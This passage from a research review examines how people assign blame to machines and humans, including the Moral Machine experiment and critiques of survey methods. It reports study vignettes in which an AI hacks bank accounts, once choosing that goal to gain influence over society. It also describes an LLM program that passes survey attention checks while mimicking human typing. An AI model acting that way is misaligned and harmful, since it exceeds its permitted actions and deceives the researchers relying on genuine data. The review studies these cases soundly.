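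Intention still counts in judgments of machines, and harm in judgments of humans, so the claim is about degree. After the team adjusted for some participants judging more severely than others, the extra weight on a machine's harm shrank, and for fully intentional acts it disappeared (0.425 for machines, 0.426 for humans). Harm and intention together explained 51% of the variation in wrongness ratings for the human Alice but only 27% for the machine, so something not in the equation also influences judgments of machines. Participants rated harm, intention and wrongness themselves, so someone who disliked an action may have raised its harm and intention scores to match. That makes "moral philosophy", the team's term for these weights, rather a strong name.

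### Does blame require a mind?

The most popular explanation for these differences is mind perception. Psychologists find that people attribute two kinds of mental capacity to others, agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). Most people attribute some agency to machines but almost no experience.

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, used this idea to explain why people resist letting machines make moral decisions at all. In the first of nine studies, 242 people read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car model. They rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale, averaging 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program (d = 1.60), a far larger gap than any in the crash studies. Later studies found the same aversion for parole, medical and military decisions,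 even when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well.

The studies also found that limiting the machine to an advisory role reduced the aversion. Describing it as more expert helped only when the text made its advantage especially obvious, and describing it as more capable of feeling did not help. Participants who saw less mind in machines did object more, but that is a correlation. The last result is a problem for the theory because, if a perceived lack of feeling caused the objection, making the machine seem more capable of feeling should have weakened it.

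Experiments have found more support for agency than for experience as an influence on how people judge machines. Zhang and colleagues described a machine named Alice as having high or low agency and high or low experience. They then compared the equation for judgments of each version with the one for judgments of a human, across all combinations of harm and intention. High agency brought judgments of the machine closer to judgments of a human, but high experience did not. Dawtry and Callan gave 145 people accident reports from 24 settings, such as a car factory where a metal rod impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Changing only the equipment's label from "machine" to "autonomous robot" raised perceived agency by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale and blame by 0.29. A second study replicated the result and found no role for experience.

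Yet agency can't fully explain blame, because people credit humans with the most agency and still sometimes blame an unlucky human driver less than an unlucky automated car. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, found a similar mismatch when 975 Americans rated 26 entities. Participants rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, but held a Tesla with Full Self-Driving about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for agency but fairly low for moral responsibility.

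People may blame a machine without thinking it has a mind. In six studies with 1,492 participants, Sytsma found that people readily assign blame to a simple artifact that violates a norm, and concluded that they use the word "blame" in a "broadly normative, but not distinctively moral" way. So a blame rating for a robot may mean little more than that the robot malfunctioned. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy report that people assign some of the responsibility for a driver's accident to the car's warning system if it runs on AI, but not if it is purely mechanical, although they regard both as mere tools.

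### A robot doctor and a ventilator

Medical decisions are a harder test of these theories because the machine in the story makes a considered choice that many people support. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. The main story is set in 2051. Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never regain consciousness. A human doctor or a robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and participants rate their moral approval of the decision on a seven-point scale.

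Among 628 English speakers, approval for turning off life support was 0.76 points lower when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did. Approval for keeping it on was the same for both. The pattern was the same in a Czech version with 301 participants, where the gap for turning it off was 0.52 points.

In three further experiments, one agent made a recommendation and another made the decision. Approval for turning off life support was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. The difference was 0.81 points in Finnish and 1.04 in English. An AI that only made the recommendation still lowered approval. Bigman and Gray found that an advisory role helps, but their participants judged who should decide, while these participants judged a decision already made.

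The gap narrowed when the patient was conscious. In the fourth study, 830 people read about a terminally ill patient who is suffocating and repeatedly asks to die. For removing the respirator, the robot's disadvantage was 0.29 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that the gap also disappeared for lethal injection, but the study's comparisons show a significant gap there, as they do for withholding treatment and for a risky painkiller. Even for the respirator, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be as large as the 0.52 points in the Czech coma study. The gap also did not vary significantly with the type of treatment. This experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that a patient's request makes people more willing to accept a robot's decision.

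These results are hard to reconcile with two explanations. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that if people objected to machines because machines lack minds, approval should fall whatever the machine decides, but it fell for only one of the two decisions. The boat experiments had suggested that people judge a robot more harshly when it makes the choice they dislike. In the first coma studies, however, the robot lost approval for turning off life support, the choice participants generally preferred.

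The last two experiments tested what people believe about the machine. Doubts about its competence and difficulty knowing why it had decided as it did each partly explained the gap. Approval rose when the story gave people reason to think the agent more competent or its decision easier to understand. These findings are more useful to a hospital than a general theory of minds, since a hospital can publish error rates and require explanations. But readers had already been told that machine learning lets doctors predict outcomes accurately, and they apparently didn't apply that assurance equally to the robot. The team had preregistered every study but labelled all of them exploratory, because none of its hypotheses held consistently and "we gave up on formal theory-driven hypothesis testing".

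### An AI that robs banks

Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied crime rather than accidents in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received 87 and the AI 47. The AI received about 73 whether it had chosen only the method or had also chosen the goal, after concluding that money would increase its influence over society.

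The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table compares the blame for each role with that in the second experiment.

| What the agent did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was told to make money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

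In every part, people blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI. This is the opposite of the pattern in the lane-change crash, and it matches what the outcomes-and-intentions equations predict for deliberate wrongdoing. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from two separately recruited samples, with average ages of about 38 and 45. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little choice, whereas a human could have refused.

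### How the blame divides

When Carro and Lagnado included in the bank story a company that had developed the AI and skipped safety tests, the user's blame ratings fell significantly and the AI's hardly changed. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping the tests as for running them and ignoring the results. Simply describing the AI in more detail can also shift blame. When the story divided the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done nothing different.

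*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examines whether a humanlike AI can serve as a scapegoat for its makers. In the study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as an algorithm that put high-status staff ahead of others for COVID-19 vaccines. Each participant divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share rose by about 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. Because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's.

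Joo's later experiments removed the fixed total of blame and directly manipulated how much mind people perceived in the AI. One version introduced the vaccine algorithm as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and *Star Wars* and has a dog. People again blamed an AI more when they perceived more mind in it. The evidence that companies benefit from this is weaker. Dawtry and Callan found that people blamed a safety manager equally whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine".

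People who work with an AI or ride in a driverless car can also receive more blame than they otherwise would. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a bad moral outcome, people held a human who had worked with an AI more responsible than one who had worked with another human. It suggests this is because the human seems to be the more autonomous member of the team. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable* found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither group was driving. However, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed drivers more than mere users of autonomous vehicles, and that as the human's involvement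 fell, blame shifted to others such as the manufacturer.

Courts cannot leave any of the blame with an AI system, because it is not a legal person and can't pay damages. In the mock-juror study mentioned earlier, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 Americans in the legal idea of fault and gave each of them two cases, such as an AI that deletes a business's data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that runs the AI (its deployer). Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Assigning fault to the AI was only weakly correlated with how much agency or experience participants saw in the AI systems they use every day (0.12 and 0.11).

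The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people had originally split it the same way for a leaked manuscript, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company that ran the AI, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

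When participants divided the fault again without the AI, they gave some of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 cases where they had faulted it. In 26 of 95 cases, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them. No participant divided the fault twice with the AI included, so some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. Even small shifts can matter, because under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim whose share rises from zero to a few per cent receives no compensation.

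## What did the Moral Machine experiment do and find?

The Moral Machine was a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when someone is bound to die. Users judged what the car should do rather than who was to blame after a crash, so every answer is a norm judgment in Malle's terms. A group at the MIT Media Lab opened the site in June 2016, working with researchers elsewhere, including Jean-François Bonnefon. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The site never showed a human driver, so we can't tell from its results whether people expect something different of the car than of a person.

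### Thirteen crashes

A visitor saw two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and skull icons marked who would die. The visitor could answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" only by clicking on one of the drawings. In the example shown in the paper, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving into a barrier kills the three people in the car, a man, a woman and a boy. A button opened a written description for anyone unsure what the figures represented.

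The site presented these dilemmas in sessions of 13, though visitors could leave early or play as many sessions as they liked. At the end, it showed them which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with other people's. They could share this page with friends, which presumably helped the site spread.

Each drawing showed one to five characters at risk, chosen from 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, doctors, executives, athletes, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The team studied nine features.

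| Feature | What the two sides contrasted |
|---|---|
| Species | People against the same number of pets |
| Number | A group against an identical group with one to four extra members |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same sex |
| Sex | Female characters against their male counterparts |
| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones, from athletes to "large" people |
| Social status | Executives against homeless people, in the published estimate |
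| Lawfulness | Pedestrians crossing legally against pedestrians crossing illegally |
| Relation to the car | Passengers against pedestrians |
| Intervention | Staying on course against swerving |

Every session contained two dilemmas about each of the features from species to social status, plus one that the software generated at random. Lawfulness, relation to the car and intervention varied at random across all the dilemmas. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

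The Moral Machine was a conjoint experiment, which tested nine preferences together and separated their effects afterwards. An ordinary survey would test only one or two at a time, because each added feature multiplies the number of stories people need to judge. The team could test all nine because the site had millions of visitors.

### From clicks to an effect

The separating is mostly counting. Take 1,000 random contrasts between a larger and a smaller group, and suppose that visitors spare the larger group in 750 of them (the numbers are invented). The larger group survives 75% of the time and the smaller group 25%, so the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, of belonging to the larger group is

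$$0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50$$

The effect is an average over scenes that also differ in other ways. Suppose the car must swerve to save the larger group in half of these contrasts, and visitors spare the larger group in 360 of those 500 and in 390 of the other 500. The effect is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 when the car must swerve and 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 when it need not, and the average is again 0.50.

One side always survives, so adding 1 to an effect and halving the result gives the share of decisions that spared the favoured side. An AMCE of 0 means that visitors spared each side equally often, and an AMCE of 0.50 means that they spared the favoured side three times in four. Because this is a share of decisions, it does not show how many visitors hold the preference. An AMCE of 0.50 would result if three-quarters of visitors always saved the larger group and the rest never did, or if every visitor saved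 it in three scenes out of four, depending on who else was on the road.

The site showed scenes without traffic signals more often than scenes with them, so the team gave the rarer scenes more weight in the analysis. Passengers can't jaywalk, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without signals, and compared legal with illegal crossing only where both groups were on foot.

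### The ranking

The strongest preference was for sparing people over pets, followed, in order, by sparing more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, people of higher status over people of lower status, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest was a slight preference for the car to stay on course. Awad and colleagues single out the three strongest as possible building blocks for machine ethics.

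The paper shows most of the nine effects as bars, but its text gives figures for age (0.49) and staying on course (0.06). These figures mean that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time, but chose to stay on course only 53% of the time.

The team also estimated each character's chance of being spared when it stood alone on one side of a fully random scene. The baby, girl, boy and pregnant woman had the highest chances. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an ordinary adult, and a cat was 16 points less likely. The criminal ranked just below the dog.

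This ranking depends partly on how the site built its scenes. In the main data, women always faced men, people always faced pets, and the young always faced the old. The site later added a few scenes in which the two sides were alike, such as women facing women, but the team left them out of the main results. The team estimated that giving such scenes equal weight would roughly halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the other three. The effect of age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, and the preference for saving more lives would almost certainly become stronger than the preference for saving people over pets. The claim that "the public cares about age nearly as much as about numbers" is therefore true only of scenes in which age always differs.

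### Who the visitors were

About 2.3 million people took part, making 17 decisions each on average. They had heard of the site and wanted to try it. With so many answers, the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so chance has a negligible effect on the estimate, but even a sample this large can still be unrepresentative.

Most people who answered an optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Among the roughly 586,000 people for whom the team had demographic information, 27% were women. The team analyzed individual differences using data from the 492,921 people who completed questions on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion.

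None of these characteristics made much difference. The largest gaps were that men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, and that more religious people were more inclined to spare humans over pets. The paper gives these gaps as 0.06% and 0.09%, but the coefficients are probably proportions, which would make them 6 and 9 percentage points. When the team split respondents by gender, age, politics and other characteristics, every subgroup had preferences in the same direction on all nine features.

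That result offers some reassurance about the self-selected sample, because having too many men does little harm if men and women largely agree. The team tested the effect of the sample's makeup for the United States by post-stratification, which reweights a sample to resemble the population. If women made up 25% of a sample and 50% of the public, for example, each woman's answers would count double and each man's would count two-thirds. The team sorted American respondents into 300 combinations of age, gender, income and education, and weighted them to match census survey data. Twenty combinations had no respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the population. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small preference for pedestrians.

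Reweighting can correct only for traits measured in both groups. It assumes that a 60-year-old woman who seeks out a game about driverless cars judges like a 60-year-old woman who doesn't, which the team calls a strong assumption. The team also did not repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries in its analysis. It falls back on the argument that the visitors resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people likely to adopt driverless cars early. That is a reasonable defence if the question is about the people who will buy the cars, but a weaker one if it is about the people the cars may hit, since pedestrians don't choose to adopt them.

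The effects were nearly the same for the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, on the left and right sides of the screen, and on phones and computers. They were also similar when the team analyzed only visitors' first complete sessions, before the results page could influence their answers. Visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the drawings, so if the drawings confused people, the published effects are probably too small.

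### Three groups of countries

The team next calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. It converted each effect to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a country lies above or below the average country. A clustering algorithm started with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose combination least increased the variation within clusters. This produced a tree of countries with three large branches.

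The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places that France once governed. Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young over the elderly, and people of higher status over those of lower status. Southern countries strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and had a weaker preference than the others for sparing people over pets. Western countries had the strongest preference for keeping the car on course. All three clusters preferred to spare lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, and pedestrians over passengers, to about the same extent.

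To see how closely this tree matches known cultural groupings, the team cut it into nine clusters and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to a long-running values survey. The team paired each cluster with one region and found that 54% of the countries were in the region paired with their cluster, a much higher share than for 1,000 random groupings.

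The clusters differ much more in how strong their preferences are than in what they prefer. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) rechecked the open data and found that all 130 countries favoured sparing more lives, the young and people of higher status. The Moral Machine's public results page makes the differences look larger because, among 117 ranked countries, it gives the one with the weakest preference a 0 and the one with the strongest a 1.

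| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's actual AMCE is 0.374, so Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69 times in 100, although the country's 0.00 looks like indifference to how many people die. Rankings also encourage stories about national character. The magazine Prospect, for example, interpreted France's fourth place for saving the most lives as a sign of its commitment to *égalité*.

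Some of the variation between countries is surely noise. A country with 101 respondents who each played one session would supply only 202 dilemmas about age, so its age effect would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. Small samples produce extreme results by chance, and the two strongest preferences for the young in the dataset are from Guernsey (0.64) and Réunion (0.60). Both seem to be missing from the public ranking, which leaves out 13 of the 130 countries without naming them.

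### What the country correlations show

Awad and colleagues then looked for national statistics that correlated with the preferences. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares how two measures rank the same countries. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Preference | National measure | Countries | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | Individualism | 87 | 0.50 |
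| Sparing the young | Individualism | 87 | 0.43 |
| Sparing the lawful | Rule of law | 122 | 0.30 |
| Sparing the lawful | Income per person | 110 | 0.34 |
| Sparing higher status | Income inequality | 98 | 0.41 |
| Sparing women | Women's health and survival relative to men's | 104 | 0.29 |
| All nine, as distance from the US | Cultural distance from the US | 72 | 0.49 |

The individualism score comes from the psychologist Geert Hofstede and is based largely on surveys of IBM employees. The rule-of-law score is a World Bank indicator of how far people trust and obey a country's rules. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule-of-law score is associated with a preference for sparing lawful pedestrians that is 3.4 percentage points stronger.

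These correlations are good evidence that the clicks were not random, because careless visitors would not have produced national averages that correlate with statistics collected independently for other purposes. The team cites this in support of the site's external validity. The correlations do not show why the preferences differ, and the team says it did not try to settle that. A national statistic can predict moral preferences well without influencing them. In the paper's supplement, for example, a country's genetic distance from the United States correlated with its Moral Machine distance at 0.58, although the genetic measure uses only genes that have no effect on behaviour. The team takes genetic distance as a marker of how long two populations have shared a history.

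A pattern among countries does not necessarily hold among the people in them. Visitors from richer countries were less willing to spare jaywalkers, but among the individuals who took the survey, income made no sizeable difference to any preference.

Self-selection is also a problem here, because the kind of person who visits the site may differ between countries. Visitors from more unequal countries showed a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people. The paper suggests that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. Its supplement offers another explanation, that well-off people are especially overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries. If so, the correlation could arise from who took part, even if the national populations had the same preferences. Post-stratifying the American sample does not rule this out.

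### What the team said the data were for

The stated aim was to measure what the public expects of driverless cars and to start a worldwide conversation before companies and regulators chose the rules. "The goal was to open these discussions to the public," Awad said in a Dezeen article, though its headline, *MIT surveys two million people to set out ethical framework*, suggests a larger aim. The 2018 paper warns that "policymakers should not embrace our data as the final word on societal preferences", since the sample may not be representative. It adds that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unpalatable.

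The team tested this idea against the rules that a German government commission on automated driving had proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as visitors did. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also prohibited distinctions by personal features such as age, which clashes with visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. The team did not conclude that Germany should change its rule, but it predicted that a strong backlash would "inevitably occur" the day a car sacrificed children. Choices in an online game can't establish that the public would react this way.

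Alongside its warnings, the 2018 paper includes a more ambitious hope that communities will decide what is right and then make sure machines follow it "unerringly". Members of the team had already helped to take a step in that direction with *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which used 18.3 million of the site's comparisons to build an algorithm that picks an outcome by simulated vote. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) later presented chatbots with scenes of the same design.

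### Later analyses and replications

The team published its data, and others have used it to ask questions that nine averages cannot answer. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) argues that nobody knows in advance which factors people use, and even a simple description of the scenes yields more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations of features. With millions of answers, the usual statistical tests also favour a more complicated theory even when it predicts only trivially better. The paper proposes training a flexible machine-learning model on the choices, then finding where a simple psychological theory's predictions differ from the model's. Those differences suggest factors that the theory has missed, whereas differences between the theory and the raw choices are often just noise.

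*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* looked at individuals instead. It kept 51,122 visitors who answered all 13 dilemmas and played only once, and counted how often each person's choices followed or broke the principles of several ethical theories. It ignored sex, fitness and social status because those theories don't distinguish between people by these traits. An AMCE of 0.50 could come from a population in which a quarter of people reject a principle or from one in which everybody sometimes sets it aside, and a count for each person can separate the two.

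Replications have been far smaller than the original. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. The studies began with the simplest possible dilemma, added features step by step, and ended with a controlled laboratory experiment. They also varied factors that the website had not, such as the perspective from which participants decided.

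Bigman and Gray, whose earlier work found that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all, used the samples closest to representative. For *Life and death decisions* they recruited 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons in what they call quasi-representative samples. They assigned some participants to a "forced inequality" condition, which used a simplified version of the Moral Machine's questions, such as whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other participants could also choose a car that treated both groups equally. Critics of the original experiment, including Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman in 2025, have focused on its lack of that option.

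## How far do the answers depend on how, and of whom, the question is asked?

Respondents usually chose a car that treats people equally when they had that option. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked British and American samples eight questions, one for each Moral Machine feature except species. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. On age, about 80% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

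### A third option

The group that had to choose gave answers close to the Moral Machine's, even though its sample was much more representative. Changing the sample had little effect compared with adding one option, which changed the answers greatly.

The results match more closely in direction than in size, at least for sex. On the Moral Machine's scale, 87.7% is an effect of 0.75, well above the site's figure for age (0.49), even though visitors to the site cared less about sex than about age. Visitors could usually base their choice on something else in the scene, such as the traffic signal or the car's path. Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only the victims' sex, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

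People might have liked the equal option only because it left out the word "kill". Bigman and Gray tested this with 843 Americans by rewording the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% picked the one that ignored personal features.

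In their published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording did affect the answers. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points between the first study and the second on half of the questions. They proposed a third version, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is as accurate as "treat equally" but much less appealing. They also argued that visitors who objected to using age could have ignored it and decided by another feature, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect.

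Their best evidence came from data that the 2018 paper had left out. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant valuing both equally. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, answers clearly favoured people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. For sex, fitness, staying on course and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, the most common answer was the midpoint. The one real reversal was on status, where visitors had spared executives over homeless people in the drawings but valued them equally on the slider.

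The two sides therefore agree about sex, fitness and status, and these preferences look like tie-breakers that few people would program into a car. Bigman and Gray give the example of race. A forced choice between black and white pedestrians might well reveal a racial bias, but it would not show that the public wants racist cars.

The two studies still disagree about age, and each method favours the answer it produced. The sliders started at positions that the site had estimated from the visitor's own choices a minute earlier, which favoured answers consistent with those choices. Bigman and Gray's respondents had not made such choices first, but an option worded "treat equally" is hard to reject. People do favour the young, but it is still unclear whether they want that preference made a rule.

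### What equal treatment leaves undecided

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a car that is heading for a woman and can spare her only by swerving into a man. It could pick at random, alternate from one accident to the next, or stay on course. All three options are impartial, meaning that the victims' characteristics, such as age and sex, play no part, but they can kill different people. Staying on course treats the two people equally only in that sense, since the woman has no chance of surviving.

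The team gave participants three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman). Each dilemma had three versions, which differed in the impartial rule offered as the third option. Participants again mainly preferred impartiality, and the impartial rule they favored most was inaction, although much of the earlier literature had assumed that people would want a random choice. Similarly, participants in a survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not this gave the best outcome.

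Some people would leave the choice to chance if the question let them. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 52 students to imagine cancelling the earnings of either one person or two, or letting a computer draw between the two outcomes. Just over half (55.8%) chose to cancel one person's earnings, and 34.6% chose the draw, which had a 50% chance of hurting two people. When 72 other students rated the morality of these choices, half gave the most points to the draw and 45.8% to cancelling one person's earnings. The samples are small, and the victims lost about €9, not their lives. Still, a question that offers only the two outcomes makes the wish to save the larger number look stronger than it is.

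### People who reject the question

The same problem arose by accident in an older project, the Robot Ethics Survey. In its Autonomous Train Dilemma, a trolley problem with an automated train, respondents answered Yes, Neutral or No to diverting the train, and had to write a reason or endorse someone else's. In one version of the survey, only 37% said Yes, whereas about 90% of people in an earlier study of the human version had accepted diverting the trolley.

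Respondents' reasons explain part of the gap. Many wrote that the train should stop, or that its designers should have given it a way to stop. Some said that the dilemma had nothing to do with robot ethics, and others chose Neutral to avoid it. A surprising number blamed the people on the tracks. The answer "it should stop" appeared under both Neutral and No, so it would be a mistake to count every No as a deontological judgment. The human version had a similar fault, because almost half of its respondents endorsed a Yes answer that assumed diverting the trolley avoided the problem altogether.

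Nobody blamed the victims in the human version, but that comparison is weak because the two surveys had different respondents and surrounding questions. People could also see earlier reasons before choosing their own, so one early remark could lead many others to give the same reason.

People who object to a forced choice can either quit or pick an answer anyway. A half-finished Moral Machine session doesn't show whether the visitor quit in protest or out of boredom. On a paid panel, quitting usually means losing the fee, so objectors have a reason to stay and answer.

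When respondents have to choose, an objector's click counts as a preference. Suppose that 80 people in 100 want equal treatment and the other 20 want the car to save the child. If 60 of the 80 pick the child, the child is chosen by 80 to 20, an effect of 0.60. A population in which 80 people wanted a rule favouring children would produce the same number. If the objectors had tossed coins, the child would have been chosen by 60 to 40, an effect of 0.20. Awad and colleagues' argument about ignoring age works only if objectors choose at random, which may be difficult for people who see a child and an elderly man on the screen.

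### Words about minds

A vignette's author also decides how much to tell the reader about the agent's thoughts. In the invented cart story, the delivery robot "steers the cart into the alley". The author could instead write that the robot "knows the woman is there and decides to steer the cart at her". The facts are the same, but in the second version the robot has knowledge and makes a decision.

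*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on how much words about mental states matter. Participants read about robots and humans whose actions had good or bad consequences. When the stories included such words, participants held both robots and humans more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also thought the human had acted more intentionally when the result was bad, but made no such distinction for the robot.

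The researchers then removed those words and clarified the question about moral responsibility, and the pattern reversed. Participants now saw more intention in actions with good consequences, and gave more praise for them, whether a robot or a human had acted. The researchers suggest that people default to a charitable explanation when nothing in the text points to a guilty mind.

The wording of the question changed along with the story, so the reversal can't be attributed to the mental-state words alone. "Responsible" can mean that somebody caused a thing, deserves blame for it or has a duty to deal with it, and a clearer question may have measured something else. Either way, a result about how people hold robots responsible may depend on a verb chosen without much thought. This is a problem for the theory that people blame a robot according to how much of a mind they think it has, since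 the wording may have led them to see a mind in it.

Answers also depend on whose perspective the reader takes. Across four experiments in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, willingness to sacrifice the passenger was highest among people who took the pedestrian's perspective and lowest among those who took the passenger's. From every perspective, though, support for saving the larger group grew with the number of lives at stake. The Moral Machine showed its scenes from above, so its visitors were spectators.

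### Who is answering

Most respondents in this field belong to paid panels. The American mine experiments and two of Bigman and Gray's three studies used Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Researchers worried about the quality of MTurk data years before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, who co-founded the rival company CloudResearch, investigated suspicious MTurk accounts between 2018 and 2023. His team showed respondents pictures of objects whose names differ in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Of the problem respondents, 96% gave the Indian name. In video interviews, the team met real people, many with little English, who answered American surveys for the money.

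Respondents who can't follow a vignette mostly add noise, which tends to hide differences between its versions. Attention checks remove some of them, but the number depends on the check. Bigman and Gray preregistered three checks for their main study, including a puzzle that required setting three sliders to suitable numbers, and excluded 647 of about 3,000 people. In their third study they asked only what day yesterday was and what respondents had eaten for breakfast, and 16 of 1,009 failed.

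Small studies also tend to miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. If the true difference between two groups is d = 0.25, the average for the human-robot asymmetry, a comparison of 40 people with 40, as in the early mine experiments, will reach statistical significance only about one time in five. In a study of that size, a difference must be at least 0.45 to reach significance, so any significant result will be at least 1.8 times the true difference. A team needs about 250 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. This alone is reason to expect the later mine studies to find a smaller difference than the 2015 paper did, even if public attitudes had not changed. The preregistered boat experiments, with 800 to 900 people each, are much less prone to these problems.

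Even a large panel can be unrepresentative. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, ran a survey about AI on both a nationally representative sample and Prolific, the panel that Bigman and Gray used for their main study. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex but differed substantially from the representative sample in its attitudes to AI. This casts more doubt on statements such as "most people want cars to treat everyone equally" than on comparisons between randomly assigned groups, though a figure of 98% could be much too high and still be a majority.

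### Answers written by machines

An AI system can now take one of these surveys by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program on OpenAI's o4-mini model and gave it an invented age, education, income and home state. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and correctly answered the comprehension question for a vignette about a disease outbreak. The software that enters the answers imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Completing a survey this way costs about $0.05 and might pay $1.50.

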